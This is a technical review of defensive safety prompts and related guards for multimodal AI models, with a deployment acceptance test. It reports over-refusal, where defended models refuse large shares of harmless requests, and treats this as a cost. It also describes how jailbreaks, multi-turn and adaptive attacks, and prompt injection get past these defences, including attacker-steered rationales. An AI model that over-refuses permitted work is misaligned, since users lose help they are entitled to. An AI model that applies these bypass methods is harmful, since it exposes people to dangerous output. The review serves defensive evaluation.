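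Zhang, Li and Lu did not test a defensive prompt, and studies that did had mixed results. AdaShield-S did little against HIMRD attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B but stopped most of them on GPT-4o. *SHIELD* (2025) presents a system that classifies each request and adds rules for its category, along with an instruction to block, reframe or forward it. Its developers report that this also works on SIUO. On LLaVA-1.5, the explicit instruction was essential, much as the refusal wording was in AdaShield's prompt.

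### Other text outweighs the defensive prompt

A model may recognise a harmful request and still comply, because it has no firm rule about which instruction takes priority. Developers train models to favour the system prompt, but this only makes them more likely to follow it. Jain and colleagues point out that attackers exploit the same ability to follow instructions that makes these models useful.

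Long conversations could weaken a prompt further. A model uses attention weights to decide how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and in each attention step these weights add up to 1. Suppose the defensive prompt has $m$ tokens with attention score $a$, and the rest of the input has $N$ tokens with score $b$. The prompt's share of the attention is

$$\frac{m\,e^{a}}{m\,e^{a} + N\,e^{b}}$$

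If all tokens have equal attention scores, a 100-token system prompt gets 20% of the attention when there are 400 other tokens, and 1% when there are 9,900. This is greatly simplified, since a model has many attention steps and can learn to give the system prompt much higher scores. The calculation makes dilution plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is.

People often cite multi-turn attacks as evidence of dilution, but the results are harder to interpret. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested six multimodal models on 200 harmful goals, with no defensive prompt. Direct requests in text got full compliance only 3.1% of the time. Three automated procedures, each with up to ten turns, did much better:

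| Procedure | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, one attempt | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Gradual escalation in one conversation (Crescendo) | 28.5% | 72.6% |
| Pressure from the first turn (Violent Durian) | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Rewriting after each attempt, with no conversation history (PAIR) | 74.8% | 92.9% |

PAIR was the most effective attack, and its success comes from trying again with feedback. A long conversation diluting earlier instructions cannot explain it, because the target model received each request without any earlier conversation.

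The full-compliance rates may also be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 58% of the judge's "full compliance" labels in a sample. If they agreed with the same share of PAIR's successes, its rate would be about 43%, still far above 3.1%. Switching between text, images and other formats during a conversation did not reliably help the attacker.

A related problem is prompt injection, in which someone other than the user puts instructions into material that the model reads. *ARGUS* (2025) tested added warnings against instructions hidden in images, audio and video. The warnings were largely ineffective and sometimes made the model less safe. Prompt injection and jailbreaks have different aims, but in both cases the model may follow other instructions despite a written warning.

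### No stored prompt matches the request

AdaShield-A adds no prompt to a request that falls below its similarity threshold, so a harmful request in an unfamiliar form may get no protection. How often this happens is unknown, because AdaShield's developers tested new topics but not new forms of attack. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of the same weakness in another kind of system. Its classifier, trained on a known attack, detected that attack well but failed on unfamiliar ones.

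An alternative, FlowGuard, learns only what harmless requests look like and flags anything unusual. It compares the model's predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together. On unfamiliar attacks its AUC stayed at about 0.88 or higher, so it ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless request about 88% of the time or more.

AdaShield-A could apply this idea by using the fixed prompt whenever nothing in the pool matches. Unmatched attacks would then get a defensive prompt, but so would most harmless requests, and the threshold was meant to prevent that.

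### The rationale and the self-check make the same mistake

An attacker can influence RapGuard's rationale, unlike a fixed prompt, because the model generates it from the image and text that the attacker supplies. If the model writes a reassuring rationale, the system places it in front of the request as safety guidance. The self-check is also exposed, because it takes as input the same image and text, along with the draft response generated from them.

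A rationale can also go wrong because the request is unclear. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that when the image and text leave the user's aim open, the model has to assume one, and a wrong assumption can lead it to reason its way to an unsafe answer. The paper proposes that the model ask the user a question. An honest user's answer can make the aim clear, but an attacker can lie about it.

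The same model makes all these judgements, so its errors are likely to coincide. Consider a system that writes a rationale for every request and checks every answer afterwards. A harmful answer reaches the user only if both steps fail. If the rationale fails on a share $a$ of harmful requests, the check fails on a share $b$, and the correlation between the failures is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

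If two steps each fail on 10% of requests, both fail on 1% of requests when their errors are independent. This rises to 5.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the second step adds no protection.

In RapGuard, the self-check comes before the rationale, so an attack succeeds only if the model produces a harmful answer and then classifies it as safe. Builders should therefore test the self-check on harmful drafts that the same model wrote, because testing it on other models' answers could overstate its accuracy in use.

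The overlap probably depends on why the model answered. If the model never detected the harm, as could happen in the wine example, it may miss the harm again during the check. The check is more likely to work if the model detected the harm and complied anyway.

This account rests only partly on measurements. LLaVA-1.5-7B judged its own answers accurately in the ECSO experiments, so the self-check and the rationale may seldom fail together when the harm is obvious. MRD's result on Qwen2.5-VL suggests that a written analysis can make matters worse. But Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the self-check and the rationale fail on the same request, so the correlation between their failures is an inference from the design.

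Using a different model for the self-check should make it less likely to repeat the main model's ordinary errors, but it offers less protection against someone who deliberately attacks both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could get past a main model and a separate detector with the same input.

### The attacker tries again

A low success rate for single attempts can still give a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

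$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*MMJ-Bench* measured an attack success rate of 2.9% for AdaShield-A on LLaVA-1.6 with the MM-SafetyBench attack. RapGuard's rate on SD+OCR images was also 2.9%. At that rate, an attacker has a 44.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a 77.0% chance in 50.

These figures are too high for someone who only repeats the same request, because the 2.9% is an average over many requests, and the model may answer some of them often and others never. In the extreme case, it always answers the same 2.9% of requests and always refuses the rest, so repeating a request doesn't change the result.

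A common way to model the cases in between is to let $p$ vary from request to request according to a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The chance of at least one success is then

$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The mean success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between two attempts at the same request is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. With a mean of 2.9% and a correlation of 0.1, the chance of success is about 27% after 20 attempts and 40% after 50.

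*Escaping Alignment* (2026) discusses why averaging over requests tends to produce a power law. The share of requests that have never succeeded after $n$ attempts falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, much more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, so a request can still succeed after many refusals.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the effect of simple repetition, though without a defensive prompt, by sampling 100 answers to each unchanged request from open models. A judge model found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while keyword scoring put this figure at 100%.

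The gap is a reason to be careful about scoring, because false alarms also accumulate over repeated answers. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, would flag at least one of 100 answers for 63% of safe requests. Even the judge's 50% may therefore be too high. A person should confirm any success that depends on a single flagged answer.

An attacker who learns from each refusal can make later attempts more likely to succeed. At the 3.1% success rate for direct requests in *MUSE*, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 27% of the time. Crescendo and Violent Durian came close to that figure, but PAIR reached 74.8%. Someone who only repeats the same request would have lower odds than 27%, because the outcomes are correlated.

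### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A fixed benchmark measures whether a defence stops particular inputs. A defence might stop them by reacting to features that an attacker can easily change, such as black lettering on a white background, without recognising the harmful goal. Adding more benchmarks only partly solves this problem. Jia and colleagues tested four attacks but did not adapt any of them to the defence it faced.

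The strongest general evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences for language models with methods chosen for each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were prompt defences. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after any untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against both as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds text optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and two adaptive methods succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked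 without them.

None of these tests involved images or a safety rationale, and the first two defences target prompt injection, so the results don't establish a success rate for RapGuard or AdaShield. They do make it unwise to assume that either would withstand attack, especially since an attacker can also change the image. RapGuard's extra self-check offers little reassurance, because adaptive attacks also succeeded at least 71% of the time against four separate detectors.

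Some newer work on multimodal models includes adaptive tests. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMShield*, report that at most 1.41% of adaptive attacks succeeded against their detector, a small network that examines the image and text before the model does. That is better evidence than a benchmark score, but the developers ran the test themselves. The lack of adaptive testing also extends beyond prompt defences. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found that none of the four diffusion-based defences it reviewed had faced a fully adaptive attacker.

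A convincing adaptive test of a prompt defence would meet these conditions, several of which come from Nasr and colleagues:

- The attackers know the design, including the defensive text, the rationale and self-check templates, and any similarity threshold.
- They attack the complete system and may change the image, the text or both. The testers record which step failed each time.
- The harmful goals are new, with none taken from the data used to write the prompt or build the pool.
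- The test includes several automated methods and skilled people. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and a group of people in all of them.
- The attackers have a generous budget, and the results show how success grows with the number of attempts, for the defended and the undefended model alike.
- People check the reported successes, because an attack can fool the judge model instead of the defence.
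- The same configuration also answers harmless requests, so that a system that refuses everything cannot pass.

An attack's success rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. When Wang, Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 in this role, Crescendo's success rate on 50 goals rose from 25% to 69%. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacking model was weak.

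### Casual misuse

A defensive prompt that fails an adaptive test can still be useful, because many people who send harmful requests will not work hard to get an answer. Nasr and colleagues make this point about detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The benchmark results support a similar case for prompts.

Suppose 1,000 people each want one harmful answer. 950 of them try once, and a defensive prompt lowers their success rate from 25% to 3%, roughly the reduction AdaShield-S achieved against FigStep images in *MMJ-Bench*. The other 50 keep trying until 95% of them succeed, with or without the prompt. The number who get a harmful answer falls from 285 to 76, and the entire reduction comes from people who try only once.

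Whether total harm falls by as much depends on what the 50 want. If they want the most dangerous information, most of the harm may remain. The benefit is also smaller on models like those in *MUSE*, which rarely comply with a direct request.

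## Deploying a prompt defence: false refusals, running cost and other safeguards

A defensive prompt that stops casual misuse also affects harmless requests, which vastly outnumber harmful ones on most services. An operator therefore has to decide whether the model needs a prompt at all, then which type to use, where to put it and what to add to it. It also helps to decide beforehand what result would justify removing the prompt.

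### Whether the model needs a prompt

The first step is to measure how often the model gives harmful answers without a defence. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 0.5% of them are harmful, which makes 5,000 harmful requests and 995,000 harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues report harmful-answer rates on SD+OCR images of 48.6% for undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.9% with RapGuard. At those rates, harmful answers would fall from 2,430 to 145.

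Out of about 996,000 harmless requests, the defended model would refuse about 5,200 if its false refusal rate were 0.52%, and about 49,800 if it were 5%. The lower rate comes from an audit, *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot, 2026). That rate covers only ordinary questions and isn't a measurement of RapGuard.

The table also includes a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Zeng and colleagues measured its undefended rate on MM-SafetyBench at 2.73%, and the table's figures for it are based on the assumption that a prompt would halve that rate.

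| Harmful-answer rate | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers prevented | False refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% to 2.9% | 0.52% | 2,285 | 2.3 |
| 48.6% to 2.9% | 5% | 2,285 | 22 |
| 2.73% to 1.37% | 0.52% | 68 | 76 |
| 2.73% to 1.37% | 5% | 68 | 730 |

Even in the first row, slightly more than half of the model's roughly 10,000 refusals are mistakes. This assumes that the model refuses all 4,855 harmful requests to which it doesn't give a harmful answer. At a 5% false-refusal rate, nine in ten refusals are mistakes.

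These benchmark rates should not be read as forecasts for real traffic. In MM-SafetyBench, the harmful phrase is nearly always in the picture, whereas many real users may type what they want, and models already refuse most direct requests. If the harmful share of traffic were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, every figure in the last column would be about ten times as high.

An operator can measure false refusals fairly directly by rerunning a random sample of logged requests with and without the defensive prompt. This doesn't work for harmful answers, because a random sample of 2,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful requests. To measure harmful answers, the operator needs a benchmark or a deliberate search of the logs for harmful requests, and the estimate will be rougher.

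### How often defended models refuse harmless requests

*Tit-for-Tat* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying figures for AdaShield. It measures the attack success rate (ASR) and the pass rate, which is the share of harmless requests that got an answer a judge model accepted. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with AdaShield.

| Model | ASR, MM-SafetyBench | Pass rate, MM-SafetyBench | Pass rate, VLGuard | MM-Vet score |
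|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.30% → 12.84% | 95.59% → 66.14% | 98.02% → 96.58% | 36.8 → 36.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 72.92% → 5.92% | 94.02% → 53.66% | 99.20% → 78.98% | 14.8 → 13.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85% → 3.98% | 97.14% → 36.73% | 97.85% → 95.70% | 47.9 → 40.4 |

AdaShield blocked most attacks on MM-SafetyBench, but on the same benchmark it cost LLaVA almost a third of its acceptable answers to harmless requests and Qwen-VL-Chat more than 60%. LLaVA's MM-Vet score hardly moved. The likely reason is AdaShield-A's similarity threshold, which exempts MM-Vet questions but not harmless requests in the style of MM-SafetyBench. (The MM-Vet scores for LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 match those that AdaShield's developers reported for this version.)

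The size of the drop is open to doubt because Hao and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and their main text doesn't explain where they got harmless MM-SafetyBench requests when the benchmark itself consists of harmful questions. A failed answer could be wrong rather than a refusal, but the undefended models passed at least 94% of the time under the same judge, so AdaShield must have caused most of the failures.

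A static prompt can similarly increase false refusals in a more recent model. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a system prompt telling it to refuse dangerous or unethical requests. On 300 harmless questions from VLSU, a test set about harm that depends on image and text together, refusals rose from 0.0% to 43.7%. On 300 harmless questions from a test of social bias, they rose from 1.3% to 10.3%. The main experiment was about pointing at objects, so the prompt also allowed the model to refuse by returning dummy image coordinates, which may have contributed to the increase.

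A rate like 43.7% applies only to requests that look risky. If such requests make up a share $r$ of harmless traffic, and the model refuses a share $a$ of them and a share $b$ of the rest, the overall rate is

$$o = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

With $a = 43.7\%$ and $b = 0.52\%$, a service where 2% of harmless requests look risky would refuse 1.4% of all harmless requests, or about 13,800 in the example. If 10% look risky, it would refuse 4.8%, close to the pessimistic case in the first table. The share that looks risky might be near 2% for a photo app, but could be well above 10% for a pharmacy, a security firm or a legal advice service.

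MOSSBench is a better guide to $a$ than MM-Vet because its requests look alarming but are harmless. Refusal rates on it differ between models even without a defence. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 15.3% of the requests, and VisionReasoner-7B, a model trained to locate objects, refused 2.3%. MOSSBench has only 300 harmless requests, so the 95% interval around 15.3% runs from about 12% to 20%.

Some harmless tasks require the model to look at harmful material. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, asked 18 undefended models to describe an image that contained a harmful instruction as text, as a content moderator might. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time and GPT-5 refused 2.8%. The scoring counts an answer that describes the image and warns about it as a refusal, which is why the human baseline scores 100% for both refusals and such answers. But GPT-4.1 gave such answers only 0.2% of the time,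 so nearly all its refusals were unhelpful. DUAL-Bench includes no defensive prompts, but one that tells a model to refuse whenever an image contains harmful text would presumably make GPT-5 refuse more often, as GPT-4.1 does.

### Which type of prompt, and what it costs to run

A static prompt is the sensible starting point. It produced most of the reduction in successful attacks in AdaShield's tests, it needs no extra model call, and anyone can read and change it. However, its effect depends heavily on the wording. Hao and colleagues placed their own short safety instructions before the user's text, and these alone cut LLaVA's attack success rate only from 78.30% to 67.34%.

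A reasonable but untested first draft might read: "Consider the image and the text together. If they ask for help with serious harm, decline in one sentence and give the reason. Describing, translating or moderating harmful material is allowed. Answer all other requests normally, and do not mention this check." The third sentence is for cases like those in DUAL-Bench, and the last keeps the safety analysis out of ordinary answers.

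A pool of stored prompts is worth building only if the operator has examples of the attacks it expects. Generating a rationale is harder to justify at present, because nobody has published how much it adds beyond a self-check and a fixed refusal. An operator could reasonably use one if the remaining failures involve individually harmless images and texts that are dangerous together, and if the rationale fixes those failures in the operator's own tests.

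Some types of defence take much longer to run than others. Hao and colleagues timed 50 harmless and 50 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests on LLaVA-1.5-13B. MLLM-Protector, in the third row, uses a separate detector and rewrites harmful answers.

| Defence | Seconds per harmless request | Seconds per harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 9.45 |
| AdaShield | 1.85 | 2.36 |
| MLLM-Protector | 3.11 | 15.24 |
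| ECSO | 4.13 | 19.02 |

AdaShield makes harmful requests much faster to process, presumably because a refusal is shorter than a set of instructions. This matters little overall because harmful requests are rare. At the assumed 0.5% share, processing a million requests would take about 513 hours with no defence, 515 with AdaShield and 1,168 with ECSO.

RapGuard should cost about as much as ECSO, because both check every draft, which at least doubles the number of model calls. In the traffic example, the service would make two million calls instead of one million, and 995,000 of the extra calls would check drafts written for harmless requests. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of those drafts and caught all the harmful ones, the rationales and second answers would add only about 25,000 more calls. An operator who wants to save money should therefore look for a cheaper check before shortening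 the rationale.

Users also wait longer to see an answer when a self-check has to approve the complete draft first, because the service can't show the text as the model writes it. Average running times don't show this delay. Defences that repeat the whole request take even longer. In the audit, running five noisy copies of each image took between 5.45 and 12.76 times as long as running the model once.

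### System prompt or user's message

No study in this literature has tested the same defensive prompt in both positions on a multimodal model with everything else held constant, so operators have to compare the two positions on the model they deploy.

The system prompt is the natural first choice for a static defensive prompt, because developers train models to give it priority and users can't write there. But some models have no system role. Shayegani and colleagues left Molmo2 out of their prompting experiment for that reason, and a defensive prompt for it has to go in the user's message.

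The attacker's image and text influence what a generated rationale contains, so putting the rationale in the system prompt would give attacker-influenced text the operator's authority. It seems safer to keep only the fixed instructions there and place the rationale next to the user's text, labelled as analysis. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

The software has to use the model's own chat format wherever the defence prompt is placed. A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show where the system prompt, the user's message and the answer begin. The audited software instead sent the prompts as plain text with a placeholder for the image, so Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B returned empty answers until the researchers switched to the proper format.

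The other five models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, returned text, so testing one member of a model family isn't enough. An empty answer is easy to notice, but a model that does answer may still treat the intended system prompt as part of the user's message. The operator would then be testing a different defence from the one it meant to deploy.

### Adding a classifier, a guard model or safety training

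A prompt gives the model an instruction, but it can't provide an independent check, enforce a refusal or change what the model has learned. Several additions are meant to address these limits.

*SHIELD* runs a classifier, either GPT-5-mini or a smaller Google model, before the main model answers. The classifier sorts the image and text into one or more of 45 categories, each with its own rules and an action. The prescribed action is to block requests for malware, for example, and to redirect medical questions towards professional help. This makes the prompt specific to the request without requiring the main model to analyse the request. Classification took 1.23 to 2.65 seconds per input.

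The developers tested 100 requests from each of five harmful sets. Non-following means that the model neither refused nor gave a meaningful answer.

| Model | Harmful answers: without → with SHIELD | Non-following: without → with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% |
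| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% |

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim of consistent reductions in both measures. Harmful answers became more common on two models and barely changed on a third. The classifier's contribution is also doubtful. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 54% of the time with the same general rules for every request, and 56% with the full system. On Llama the rate was 12% either way, although the full system reduced non-following from 44% to 36%. None of the five sets contains harmless requests, so SHIELD's effect on false refusals is unknown.

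SHIELD's "block" is only another instruction to the main model, which partly explains why LLaVA-1.5 still gave harmful answers to 62% of FigStep requests. An operator who already runs the classifier could have the software return a fixed refusal for the most serious categories without calling the main model. That would enforce the block, but every false alarm in those categories would then lead to a refusal.

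Guard models such as Llama Guard and LLaVAGuard work in this way, and the surrounding software acts on their verdict, although adaptive attackers can get past them too. Results depend heavily on the detector. In tests by Hao and colleagues, MLLM-Protector barely changed LLaVA's pass rate, which stayed at 94.52%, but reduced ASR only from 78.30% to 56.21%. Yet in tests by Jia and colleagues, the same method almost eliminated the encoded MML attack on GPT-4o, so a guard that reads finished answers may be worth adding mainly against disguised requests.

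An operator with access to the weights can also strengthen the prompt's effect. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *GuardAlign* that a model with a safety prefix sometimes refuses, writes "However", and then gives the harmful answer. They found that LLaVA's attention to the prefix faded in the deeper layers. Their method boosts that attention in the middle layers and blanks out parts of the image that resemble any of a list of unsafe categories. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe answers to FigStep fell from 58.60% to 3.40%, and accuracy on a general visual test rose slightly, from 78.51% to 79.21%. Blanking out suspicious parts of an image would be a poor choice for a moderation tool, which needs to see them.

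Safety fine-tuning changes the model's default behaviour, so it doesn't rely on the model prioritising a particular piece of text. But it can cause even more false refusals than a prompt. VLGuard did well against attacks in *MMJ-Bench*, but Shayegani and colleagues cite another group's finding that fine-tuning on VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 21.0% to 95.0%.

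The choice of training data can prevent many of these false refusals. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a mix of refusals and sensitive but harmless requests, keeping the original model's correct answers to the harmless ones. Refusals of harmful VLSU questions rose from 78.0% to 92.9%. The fine-tuned model refused 2.0% of the 300 harmless VLSU questions, compared with 43.7% under the system prompt. That comparison favours fine-tuning, because the training data came from the same collection. On MOSSBench, which was not used in training, refusals rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

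An operator who controls the model's weights and has suitable data should consider fine-tuning before building an elaborate prompt system. If the model is available only through a provider's interface, combining a static prompt with a guard model is more realistic.

### What xAI discloses about its own prompts

Developers use defensive prompts in products. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) states that the company deploys this coding model with a fixed system prompt prefix that reminds it of the safety policy. xAI had also trained the model on examples of correct refusals. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says the company's most basic safeguard is to "train and instruct" its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes.

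xAI adds filters as well. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests with the production system prompt, which is good practice, and describes a separate model that filters inputs. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the rate of answers that violate the policy is 0.00 for harmful chat requests and 0.01 to 0.02 when the user adds a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks that a model carries out with tools, it is 0.30.

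These are xAI's own results, and because the company also relies on training and filters, they can't show how much the system prompt contributes. They suggest that good refusal behaviour in chat may not carry over to tool use. Shayegani and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models for image coordinates instead of a written answer. With no safety prompt, the average refusal rate across five models fell from 62.9% to 19.4% on the same harmful VLSU requests, and adding safety prompts did not close the gap.

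### An acceptance test

The operator should set the limits below before seeing any results, and test the exact system it plans to launch. Nutfullin and colleagues found that no configuration was best for every model and type of request, so results from another product are a weak substitute for this testing.

Before launch, the operator needs this evidence:

- **A baseline.** The undefended model, in its own chat format and with images attached, gives harmful answers often enough for a prompt to prevent a worthwhile number.
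- **A fall in harmful answers.** The fall is larger than chance would explain, and it comes from refusals or safe help. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, count refusals, failures to follow the request and harmful answers separately. Llama 3.2 Vision failed to follow 84% of FigStep requests in their tests, so a low ASR alone would have made it look better trained to refuse than it was.
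- **Few refusals in ordinary traffic.** The sample has to be large. With no refusals in 600 harmless requests, the upper end of the 95% interval is still 0.64%, or about 6,300 refusals in the traffic example.
- **Few refusals of risky-looking requests.** MOSSBench is a start, but the operator should add harmless requests from its own field, such as questions about drug doses for a pharmacy.
- **A test of every kind of output.** If the model can return coordinates or call tools, harmful requests should ask for those too.
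- **An adaptive test.** People who know the prompt try to get past it.
- **A simpler rival.** A system with a pool or a rationale has to beat a static prompt, and one with a self-check has to beat the same check followed by a fixed refusal.
- **A complete record.** It includes the exact versions of the model, prompt, software and judge, and the answers as users would see them, scored by meaning instead of keywords.

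After launch, the operator can run a fixed set of harmless and harmful requests every week and whenever the provider updates the model. Several signs point to a failure:

- Refusals of the harmless set rise, or users start rephrasing ordinary questions to get an answer.
- Answers arrive empty, or contain a safety analysis and nothing else.
- The self-check stops flagging drafts, or suddenly flags many more.
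- Refusals continue into instructions after a word such as "However".
- One account receives a long series of refusals and then a full answer.
- With stored prompts, the share of requests that match the pool changes sharply, which could mean either a new form of attack or a new group of harmless users.

Some of these call for a repair, but an operator should remove the prompt if it no longer measurably reduces harmful answers, or if its false refusals do more harm than the prompt prevents. Suppose an operator considers one harmful answer as bad as 50 false refusals. In the traffic example, the prompt is worth keeping on LLaVA-1.5 at either refusal rate, since it causes 2.3 or 22 false refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. On Qwen3-VL it causes at least 76, so the operator should remove it.
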